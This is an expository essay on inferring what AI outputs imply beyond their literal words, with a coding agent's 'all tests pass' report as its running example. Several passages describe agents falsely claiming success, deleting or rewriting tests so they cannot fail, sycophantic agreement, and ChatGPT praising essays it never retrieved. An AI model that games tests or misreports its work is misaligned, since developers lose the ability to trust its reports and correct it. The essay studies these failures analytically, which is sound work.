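# Inferring What an AI Output Implies Beyond Its Literal Content, Including Outputs Produced to Mislead

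## The difference between what an output says and what it shows

An output is anything an AI system returns to a reader, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Its literal content is what its words mean by the conventions of the language. A reader can also treat the fact that the system produced these words rather than others as evidence, and may be able to infer something from it about the world, the system or the conditions under which the system worked, even if the text mentions none of them. The theories that explain when such inferences are sound, most of them older than language models, come from the philosophy of language, probability theory and the study of signalling in economics and biology.

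A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, edits and runs software on a user's behalf. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug, does not watch it work, and receives the message "the bug is fixed and all tests pass". (A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one.) This situation is now common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so the agent's report often becomes the main account of what it did. The study found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports sampled.

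The message contains two literal claims, that the fault is gone and that every test passes. The second can be true while the first is false, because tests cover only what their writers thought to check.

Most developers who read "All tests pass" would infer that the agent ran the tests, ran them on the repaired code, and left them unaltered, though the message states none of this. If the agent had deleted the one test that failed, the message would still be true of the remaining tests. Philosophers call this kind of suggestion an implicature. The speaker conveys it without saying it, and the hearer infers it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating.

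The message also indicates that the code probably works, and the developer can infer this without assuming cooperation. Someone who had recorded how often the code worked after similar messages in past repairs could draw the conclusion from that record alone. They wouldn't need to know English, as long as they could recognise the string of letters.

The message also shows something about the agent, whether the report is true or false. The agent stopped at this point instead of carrying on or asking for help, and something in its training or instructions makes a closing message of this form likely. The developer may have other evidence as well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and the report, which are text the agent wrote, from the log, which is the sequence of tool calls it executed. A developer can check the log to see whether the agent ever ran the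 tests, whatever it reported.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

In the philosophy of language, Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean", and the distinction helps to sort these cases. One use is saying of a patient that "those spots mean measles". The other is saying that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. The sentences look alike, but Grice gave five tests on which they differ.

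Grice distinguished the natural meaning of spots that mean measles from the non-natural meaning of three rings of a bus bell that mean the bus is full. The most important difference concerns truth. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. The rings also support a conclusion about "what was meant" by them, and about somebody, the conductor, who meant it or should have, while the spots support neither. We can put what the rings mean in quotation marks (they mean "the bus is full"), but spots do not mean "he has measles" in that sense. Finally, "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" is a fair restatement of the claim about the patient, but the corresponding sentence about the bell is not a fair restatement of what the rings mean.

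He added to the last test that a sentence such as "The fact that somebody rang three times means the bus must be full" may well be true, although it does not restate what the rings mean. One signal can therefore have both kinds of meaning, which matters a good deal for AI outputs. Three rings mean "full" by convention. If the conductor is careful and the bell works, the ringing is also connected with full buses, much as spots are with measles. When the conductor miscounts, that connection fails, but the rings still mean "full" by convention.

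The agent's message also has both kinds of meaning. Its words non-naturally mean that the bug is gone, even if the bug is still there. The fact that the agent produced them may also naturally mean various things. But Grice's natural meaning allows no exceptions, and an agent's reports are often but not always right, so the message does not naturally mean, in his sense, that the code works. A looser notion, the natural sign, is more useful here. A natural sign is a thing or event that indicates another through a regular connection, without anyone intending it to, as smoke indicates fire. Such a sign can be wrong in a particular case and still be worth heeding.

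Grice analysed non-natural meaning in terms of intention. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, through the audience's recognition of that intention. The last condition excludes a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't tell the detective anything by leaving the handkerchief, and his plan depends on the detective not seeing the intention. The condition also distinguishes showing a photograph from showing a drawing. If a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X, it would raise Mr. X's suspicions even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if Mr. X thought the person who drew it was informing him of something, not just doodling.

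A test log is closer to the photograph, and the sentence "all tests pass" is closer to the drawing. A developer who relies on the log is relying on a causal process that runs from the code to the printed result, while one who relies on the sentence is taking the agent's word for it. Logs can still mislead, just as people can stage photographs and plant handkerchiefs. If an agent has rewritten the tests so that they cannot fail, its log will look just like the log of a successful repair.

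Grice's definition requires a speaker with intentions, so whether it applies to a language model is disputed. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states about anything, because the words depend on a linguistic system that already exists. The title of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) states the opposite view. The dispute does not affect natural signs, such as the spots that indicate measles, because they don't depend on intentions.

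### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so each token depends on the request and on everything generated so far, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains. Developers first train the model on a large body of documents, adjusting it to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). When generating text, the program usually draws each token at random with these probabilities, so the same request can produce different results. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, that an agent may therefore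 satisfy a requirement on one run and fail it on the next. A single report is one of many the agent might have produced.

Further training then changes which outputs are likely. In the most common method, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model towards responses that score well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the higher the reward, the more strongly training reinforces the response. Rewards can also come from automatic checks, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes, such as whether code passes its tests. Yang and colleagues warn that current rewards may favour replies that announce completion, while the accuracy of an agent's account of its own work is harder to measure. The model also acts on instructions that its reader may never see. OpenAI has its models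 give priority to the company's instructions, then the product developer's, then the user's, and its *Model Spec* (2025) lists among the risks that a model may follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. If a product's developer had written "close every task with a short positive summary", the same words, "the bug is fixed", would be weaker evidence of a repair.

### How far a report should move its reader

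How much weaker or stronger is a question that probability theory can answer, given the right figures. Bayes's rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the output, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the output if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

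Suppose that the agent's fixes work in 60% of cases. It reports success in 95% of the cases where the fix works, and in 60% of those where it does not. In the remaining cases it admits failure. The prior odds that the fix works are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio of a success report is 0.95 divided by 0.60, which is about 1.58. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 2.38, or a probability of about 70%. The developer began at 60%, so the message has moved the figure by some ten points. Counting cases leads to the same place:

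| Out of 100 repairs | Fix works | Fix does not work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Agent admits failure | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 81 success reports, 57 are true. An admission of failure gives the developer far better evidence, because the agent seldom admits failure when it has succeeded. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.40, or one eighth, which lowers the probability that the fix works from 60% to about 16% (3 cases in 19).

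It is tempting to look at the 95% and conclude that the agent is a reliable reporter. The 95% settles very little without the other figure. An agent that reported success in 95% of its successes and only 5% of its failures would have a likelihood ratio of 19, and its message would raise the probability from 60% to about 97%. The starting point matters as well. In the University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds*, a statistics lesson, a drug test has the same ratio of 19, but only 2% of the athletes take drugs, and after a positive result the probability of doping is still only about 28%. The likelihood ratio measures what the output contributes. (One can also express the contribution in bits, the unit of information theory.)

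The coding agent's figures are invented, but a false-success rate of 60% is plausible. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that agents claimed success in as few as 3% of their failures in one customer-service setting, while coding agents built on older models such as GPT-4o did so in 75.8% of theirs. Two other agent designs in the coding data always recorded success on completion, whatever the outcome. Their success reports have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a reader who knows this should not change their estimate of whether the task succeeded.

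A pass on an agent's own tests can be nearly as uninformative. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents extend software features in stages and checked the new behaviour with tests the agents could not see. The new behaviour passed in 50.4% of all stages. It passed in 52.7% of stages where the agent's own last test had passed and in 45.2% of stages where that test had failed. By the odds rule, these shares imply likelihood ratios of about 1.1 for a pass and 0.8 for a failure. These were test results rather than reports, and the agents may have written poor tests, but the results suggest that bad news from an agent is not always as informative as it is in the invented example.

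A developer who wants to apply the rule to a real agent needs a source for the figures, and so has to ask what connects the agent's outputs to the world. A record of past reports supports a figure for the next report only while the conditions that produced the record hold, and a new version of the model or a change in its hidden instructions can change those conditions.

An output may also be chosen for its effect on readers. If training has rewarded reports that readers liked, the agent will tend to produce similar ones, and some of those may be misleading even though every sentence in them is true.

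The remaining question is why the agent reports success when it has failed. An agent might have a false-success rate of 60% because it never checks its work, because its training taught it to end every task on a confident note, or because it detects failures and conceals them. The likelihood ratio and the 70% for the code are the same in each case. But what the developer should expect on the next task, or after adding a check, may be quite different, and it is unclear how far the content of a report could ever distinguish the three.

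## Literal meaning and implicature when the writer is a machine

The distinction between what an output says and what it shows assumes that it says something. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it does not. Their argument has two premises:

- **P1:** An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions.
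- **P2:** Language models do not have intentions of that kind.
- **Conclusion:** The outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The dispute also matters to the developer with the coding agent, because if "all tests pass" has no literal meaning when an agent outputs it, then it isn't false, even if half the tests fail.

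### Whether an output has a literal meaning

The case for P1 starts with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her words would be true if "bat" were taken to mean the sporting equipment. What she said seems to depend on what she had in mind. The same issue arises with context-sensitive words such as "tall". "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. On their view, the speaker's intention determines which comparison counts.

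Their other cases include quantifiers, such as "all". "All tests pass" could refer to the tests in the file the agent edited or to every test in the project. If only an intention can determine which is meant, and the agent has none, there is no fact about which claim it made.

The general argument for P1 is that marks on a page have no meaning in themselves. The same marks could belong to indefinitely many possible languages, so something must connect a writer to the conventions of one of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the writer's beliefs and intentions can do this, though these need not be conscious. It is enough if a thought about the animal, rather than the sporting equipment, leads Sita to use the word "bat".

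The argument for P2 is based on how models work. A program first cuts text into tokens, favouring sequences of characters that occur often, whether or not they mean anything. The token for "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers it processes shows that they represent words. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions it had would be about tokens.

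Externalists resist P1 because they hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, especially the history that connects the word with the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that a model's training text consists of strings with such histories, and suggest that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. In one of their examples, Luke first learns of the mathematician Peano from an article whose only content is that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats the claim. It is false, since Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke knows nothing else about him. If Luke can refer to Peano after only reading that article, perhaps a model can also refer to people and things it has only encountered in text.

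Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to borrow it. They cite Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as whoever passed it on. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I haven't borrowed its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

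Ostertag raises a different objection in *Language Models and Externalism* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025). He asks why "water" refers to H2O. The word's history explains why it doesn't refer to a lookalike liquid on another planet, since that liquid played no part in the history. But people have never dealt with water without also dealing with oxygen, so the history alone can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag considers the reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word only to pure samples of H2O in their scientific work. He rejects it, partly because chemists' usage varies with the experiment, and partly because deferring to only the right uses seems to require beliefs that this kind of externalist wanted to do without.

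This seems a good objection to the idea that history alone determines reference, but it is less clear that it counts against language models in particular. However "water" came to refer to H2O and not to oxygen, it did so before anyone trained a model on English speakers' writing. The question is whether a model can inherit that reference without intending to. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

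Some externalists would not reassure the developer anyway. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) warn that an output can have the form of an English sentence without having its meaning. Showing that the output "Lucie is high risk" means that Lucie is high risk takes a further and controversial argument. The output might instead express something for which people have no words.

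With older software, the meaning of an output plausibly comes from the people who built the system. A test runner prints "all tests pass" because a programmer wrote that string and tied it to a condition. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that this explanation doesn't carry over to chatbots. Engineers design the process that produces the text, but no engineer decides that a particular reply should contain the phrase "those pieces", or what the phrase should refer to. So a programmer's intention may well explain what "all tests pass" means in the log, but not what it means in the agent's message.

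Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, as P2 requires, but they reject P1, even for people. Much of their evidence comes from mistakes. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" instead. The answer is false and loses the point, even though the contestant never intended to say "rats". In another example, a doctor sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test on a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

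On their account, the process that selected a word determines which word it is and what it means. The contestant's mind activated the entry for "rats" in a mental store of words, an entry whose history runs back through other speakers to the coining of the word. They argue that language models also acquire words from text with the right history and select among them when generating a sentence. They compare the models to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves even though it does not intend to follow the rules.

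Their description of the selection process also weakens one of the arguments for P2. The token for an ambiguous word has a fixed number, but the network then computes more numbers for each occurrence, based on the surrounding text. Training makes these numbers differ for "racket" depending on whether the nearby words are "tennis" and "serve" or "din" and "banging", so a model can distinguish the two words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still answer that numbers don't come with an interpretation, however finely a network sorts them.

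Sita's bat example is compatible with both accounts. Stone and Stojnić can agree that she spoke falsely, because her mind selected the word for the animal. The contestant's "rats" is harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who need to explain how a word can keep its meaning when nobody intended to use it. They might reply that the contestant was at least trying to speak English, which seems fair. If so, the slip shows that a word can keep its meaning when the speaker didn't intend that particular word, but not that it would keep its meaning if the speaker had never had any intentions at all, which is the case in dispute.

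Even if the sceptics are right, the developer can still learn from the agent's message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. On their account, readers give an output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it and choosing the interpretation most likely to teach them something. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions bats, it makes sense to think of the animal rather than the sports equipment. The developer can also still treat the agent's message as a natural sign of a repair, which doesn't require pretending that a speaker produced it.

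The developer would no longer be entitled to call the report false, and would have to complain instead that the string tends to give readers false beliefs. Stone and Stojnić find this kind of paraphrase cumbersome, and they note that the usual criticisms of chatbots, such as that they invent quotations, presuppose that outputs can be true or false. In practice, both sides would have the developer interpret "all tests pass" as a competent English speaker would.

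### How an implicature works

Implicature raises a separate problem because it is usually understood as something a speaker means. Stone and Stojnić argue that the sentences chatbots output have meaning, but leave aside whether a chatbot means anything by them. A reader could accept their argument and still wonder whether a chatbot's "some tests pass" implies that some tests fail.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice set out what the cooperation behind an implicature involves, in four groups of maxims:

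- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

A hearer works out an implicature by asking what the speaker must think if they are following these maxims. Suppose a human colleague writes to a developer that "some tests pass". "All tests pass" would have been just as short and more informative, so a cooperative colleague who knew that all the tests passed would have written that instead. So the colleague either doesn't know whether they all pass or knows that they don't. If the colleague has evidently seen the full results, the developer can conclude that some tests fail.

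That last condition is easy to forget. A colleague who has run three of forty tests can write "some tests pass" in good faith, and the developer should conclude only that nobody has checked the rest.

An inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one is called a scalar implicature. The strength of these inferences varies from word to word. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people reliably infer "not all" from "some", but are less inclined to infer "not hot" from "warm".

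Other implicatures depend entirely on the context. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves". The answer implies no, but the same words wouldn't imply that in a conversation about the weather. If a developer asks the agent whether it has run the tests and it answers "the code compiles", the developer will probably assume that it hasn't.

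A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. "Some tests pass, in fact all of them do" is slightly odd but consistent, whereas "all tests pass, but one fails" contradicts itself. This helps check whether a message literally states something or only suggests it. "All tests pass" suggests that the writer has just run the tests. Adding "according to last week's log" cancels that suggestion but leaves the claim about the tests in place.

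*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers et al., 2026) defines implicature and cancellation in terms of probability. An utterance implicates a belief if it makes the belief more probable than its negation, given what the participants mutually accept. A later remark cancels the implicature if it lowers that probability. In the paper's example, Bo offers to help, and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds that they must have got around to it by now, which makes that belief less probable.

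### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model, from Frank and Goodman's *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), expresses the reasoning about "some" as arithmetic. Suppose either all the tests pass or only some do, and the developer initially considers these equally likely. The writer has seen the results and can write "some tests pass" or "all tests pass". The model has three steps.

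1. A literal reader rules out only what the words rule out. "All" leaves one possibility, with probability 1. "Some" is true in both cases, so each keeps its probability of 0.5.
2. The writer prefers words that would lead the literal reader to the truth, and chooses each message in proportion to the probability that this reader would then give to the actual state. If only some tests pass, "all" would be false, so the writer always writes "some". If all pass, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, so the writer chooses "some" one time in three.
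3. The developer, who knows that the writer chooses words in this way, applies Bayes's rule to the word "some".

P(not all pass | "some") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose a writer is three times as likely to write "some tests pass" when some tests fail as when none do. The word "some" then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of "not all". This ratio comes entirely from how the writer chooses words, since the sentence is literally true in both cases. If a system writes "some tests pass" in both cases, perhaps because its instructions contain that phrase, the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who initially gave "not all" a probability of 0.5 should then stay at 0.5, even though the sentence has the same literal meaning as before.

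The result for other writers depends on how often they write "some" when every test passes:

| Writer | Chance of "some" when all pass | Probability of "not all" after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers informative words | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Prefers them more strongly (scores squared) | 1/5 | 0.83 |
| Always writes "some" | 1 | 0.50 |
| Equally likely to be the first or the third | 2/3 | 0.60 |

The last row probably best describes the position of a developer using an unfamiliar agent. The inference to "not all" still has some value, but it is weak.

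The calculation doesn't require the writer to have intentions. The developer needs only the figure in the middle column, and could estimate it by counting how often an agent wrote "some" when every test had passed. So even if Grice's explanation of implicature doesn't apply to a machine, the corresponding inference can still be sound. For a human colleague, the developer can roughly estimate the figure without counting, by assuming the colleague is cooperative, but has to ask what could justify such an estimate for a machine.

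### Whether training can replace cooperation

Training may explain why "some" in a model's output suggests "not all". The people who wrote the training text mostly chose "all" over "some" when they knew that "all" was true, and a model that predicts such text well should reproduce the habit. Later training on human preferences may strengthen it, since people who compare answers presumably like informative ones.

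Preference training scores texts, and Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees the scores will consistently favour texts that convey any particular proposition. They imagine a sycophantic system, one that tends to agree with its user. The user asks which of P and Q is right and adds, "I think it's P". The system answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The second half of the answer is informative, but the "yes" is not, because it appears either way. A person who said "yes" would be conveying agreement.

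Stone and Stojnić also discuss a real conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing which to show a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had not written. When she objected, it replied that it could usually read posts on Medium, but that Substack was more restricted and it had been unable to retrieve one of her essays there. A cooperative writer who drew that contrast would be implying that they had read the Medium pieces. The reply had the structure of an ordinary implicature, but the implied conclusion was false because ChatGPT had not retrieved the Medium pieces either. This is one conversation with a system from early 2025, chosen because it went so badly wrong, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

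Filling in the middle column for real systems would require measuring how often they write "some" when "all" is true. Two recent experiments on a related question measured how models interpret words like "some" when others use them.

Kou and colleagues studied reasoning models, which generate working text before they answer. They gave the models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They compared the answers with the working text switched on and off, or with more and less of it. More reasoning made 30 of 40 openly available models less likely to infer "not all" from "some", or "not both" from "or". For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the share of "not all" answers fell by 51.3 percentage points. For GPT-5, it fell by 20.6 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. Some models changed in the opposite direction, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro,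 for which the share rose by 8.9 points.

The researchers also cut the working text short at various points and made the model answer at once. The smaller Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" in 35.8% of cases with no working text, in 52.0% after the first 128 tokens, and in 1.1% with the full text. It seems to reach the everyday interpretation early and then abandon it. The literal answer is logically correct, since "some boys play" is true if all of them do, but most speakers would not want a listener to take it that way. The same models generally got better, or at least no worse, at understanding indirect answers such as the one about the gloves.

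The share of "not all" answers also varied widely with training. In the OLMo-3 family, when models answered without writing out their reasoning, it fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of reasoning. In Tülu-3 it fell from 46.2% to 14.1% after training on preferences. It rose from 41.0% to 85.9% when a model was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. These comparisons between successive versions of models don't establish what caused the changes, and all the main results come from forced choices between fixed answers. The results do suggest that developers shouldn't assume two models interpret "some" the same way.

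The experiment by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used 271 implicatures, each paired with a remark that cancels it. On implicatures involving "some" and "all", the best models matched the perfect human score. But two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, also scored perfectly when the researchers removed the sentence containing "some" and asked only whether the implied belief was true, so they may just have rated "not all" statements as plausible. Implicatures from recorded telephone conversations were much harder. People recognised 78% of them and the best model 60%, while all the other leading models did worse than chance.

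Models also handled cancellation worse than people did. In the telephone conversations, people recognised the implicature and then revised it after the cancelling remark in 72% of cases, against 40% for the best model. GPT-5.4 did so in only 32% of cases, though it nearly always kept its interpretation after an irrelevant remark, as it should. Later models may do better.

These experiments tested models as readers, and a model could write "some" as people do even if it interprets the word differently. Still, in the rational speech act model, a writer avoids "some" when all the tests pass because a reader could infer that some failed. If a model doesn't infer "not all" from "some", there is one less reason to expect it to use the word carefully. Such a model may also misread what people tell it. If a developer says that "some of the tests failed", an agent may treat this as compatible with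 all of them having failed.

An easy precaution in both cases is to replace the implicature with a literal claim. "41 of 43 tests pass" leaves little to infer about how many fail, and if the count is wrong, the statement is false rather than just misleading.

### Length and tone

Readers also draw conclusions from features of an answer that are hard to replace with a number. A long, detailed explanation from a colleague suggests that they have studied the problem, partly because explaining takes effort and partly because a cooperative person with little to say would say little. But a language model can explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one.

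Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence, measured by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. People who saw the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

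Tone can mislead in the same way. Stone and Stojnić recount that ChatGPT replied to Guinzburg's first link by calling the essay "a stunning piece". From an editor, this would be some evidence that the essay was good, because editors don't say it of everything and have usually read what they praise. ChatGPT had not retrieved the text, so its praise could not have depended on the content and was no evidence of how good the essay was (a likelihood ratio of 1).

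Tone can still be informative. Steyvers and colleagues also altered the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, with doubtful language where the model was unsure. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could interpret hedged and confident language as they would from a person because the wording now depended on the model's internal confidence, which was related to whether its answers were right.

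## Information as a change in probability

Hedged wording was informative in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and ChatGPT's praise was not, because only the hedging depended on the facts readers wanted to know. Mathematics from communications engineering lets us define this dependence without mentioning speakers, intentions or conventions.

### What Shannon's theory measures

The engineer Claude Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a communication channel, such as a telephone line, needs. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948, reprinted 1957) treats a message as one selected from a set of possible messages and sets aside its meaning as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

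The theory measures uncertainty in bits. Learning which of two equally likely things has happened removes one bit of uncertainty, and learning how a die has landed removes about 2.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 6). If the possibilities are not equally likely, the average uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. If a coding agent's fixes work in 60% of cases, the entropy is about 0.97 bits per repair.

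Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, explains such a figure in terms of compression. A long record of repairs will almost certainly contain about 60% successes. Someone who gave code numbers only to sequences with about that share of successes could send the results of 1,000 repairs in about 971 bits instead of 1,000. The entropy therefore describes the source of the messages, and applies to a single message only as part of a long series.

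Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Before the developer reads the agent's report, their uncertainty about the fix is 0.97 bits. Afterwards it is about 0.83 bits, averaged over success reports and admissions of failure, so the mutual information is about 0.14 bits.

This figure does not specify what any particular message indicates. If someone reprogrammed the agent to swap its two messages, it would write "the bug is fixed" exactly when it would previously have admitted failure. The mutual information would still be 0.14 bits, but each message would indicate the opposite of what it did before.

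### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted a theory of what a single signal indicates. He pointed out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, but there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* therefore went back to the probabilities from which Shannon calculated his averages. The definition, which Dretske restated in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), is in essence:

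- **Definition:** A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is a thing, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol left only if the tank cannot be empty when the gauge shows that reading.

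Dretske illustrates the role of k with chess. Suppose you learn that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If you already know that other pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have moved to, you have also received the information that it is on the remaining one. Someone who doesn't know where the other pieces are learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

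A signal also carries no information about a fact the receiver already knows. Jäger's *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* (2004) gives the example of Jenny, who has a distinctive knock. For someone who hasn't seen her, the knock carries the information that she has arrived. It doesn't for someone who watched her walk up to the door, because that person already gives her arrival a probability of 1. For a developer who has already established that the fix works, the agent's report likewise carries no information about it.

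The connection between the signal and the state must also be more than coincidence. When the thermometer in Dretske's room reads 72°F, it carries information about his room because it would have shown something else if the room had been colder. It carries no information about your room, even if your room is also at 72°F.

The definition implies that a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. If a bug is still there, the sentence "the bug is fixed" does not carry the information that the bug is fixed. For Dretske, false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. His notion resembles Grice's natural meaning in this respect.

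A signal can also carry information beyond what its words mean. When Herman says he won't come to the party, that is all his statement means, but it may carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he can speak English.

Dretske used the definition to explain knowledge, at least the kind we get from perception. On his account, you know that s is F when the information that s is F causes you to believe it. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and then knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been knocking, you don't know it, even if it is your friend, because the pattern that carries the information didn't cause your belief. By the same reasoning, a developer who assumes that any message from the agent means success doesn't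 come to know that the code works, even if the agent's report is perfectly reliable.

### Why the probability has to be 1

A threshold of, say, 0.9 would make the definition much easier to satisfy. Dretske had three reasons for rejecting it.

If a probability of 0.9 were enough for a report to carry information, a report could give a probability of 0.91 to the claim that the bug is gone and 0.91 to the claim that the fix broke nothing else, while the probability that both are true was below 0.9. The report would then carry each piece of information separately but not the two together, which Dretske thought unacceptable.

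Another argument against a threshold below 1 concerns chains of signals. If the sound in your hallway carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, the sound should carry the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske called this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. A threshold below 1 violates this principle. Suppose an agent writes a report on a test log, the report is then summarized, and each step preserves the truth with a probability of 0.91. If an error at either step spoils the result, the summary is correct with a probability of 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. Each step would pass a threshold of 0.9, but the whole chain would not. After ten such steps, the probability would be about 0.39.

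Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag containing 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red just from knowing the bag's contents. You also do not know that your ticket will lose a fair lottery with a million tickets, even though you should be confident that it will.

### Channel conditions

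Dretske argued that a signal can meet this standard even though a voltmeter's spring might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might interfere with it. We measure how one thing varies with another only by holding other things fixed, and he called these fixed background facts channel conditions. He treated departures from them as "irrelevant alternatives", with a probability of 0 in the calculation. He compared this with calling a refrigerator empty without counting the molecules of air inside.

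But some alternatives are relevant. If Jimmy has a twin brother who might be the person coming through the door, you can't know by sight that it is Jimmy, even if the twin rarely comes home at that hour. Dretske admitted that the line between relevant and irrelevant alternatives is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but thought the same was true of our ordinary concept of knowledge.

For a test log, the channel conditions would include the following:

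- The test program actually runs the tests it lists.
- The tests are the ones the developer intended.
- The log comes from the current version of the code.
- Nobody has altered the log since.

If the developer can hold all of these fixed, a log showing that 43 tests passed carries the information that they passed. But an agent with permission to edit the tests is like a prankster with access to the voltmeter's spring. The developer can't treat interference as an irrelevant alternative without some reason to think the agent hasn't used that permission, such as having withdrawn it before the agent started work.

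The agent's own message is a much worse candidate for carrying this information. A false report of success can't be an irrelevant alternative if the agent makes one in 60% of its failures. Even a much better agent would usually sample its words from a probability distribution, and "all tests pass" would still have some small probability after a failed run. One could perhaps ignore that possibility if it were as remote as the failure of a good voltmeter's spring, but Yang and colleagues' sample of agent reports suggests that it is not remote at present. So even a true message from the agent does not carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that the fix works. The same would apply to nearly all language model output about the world.

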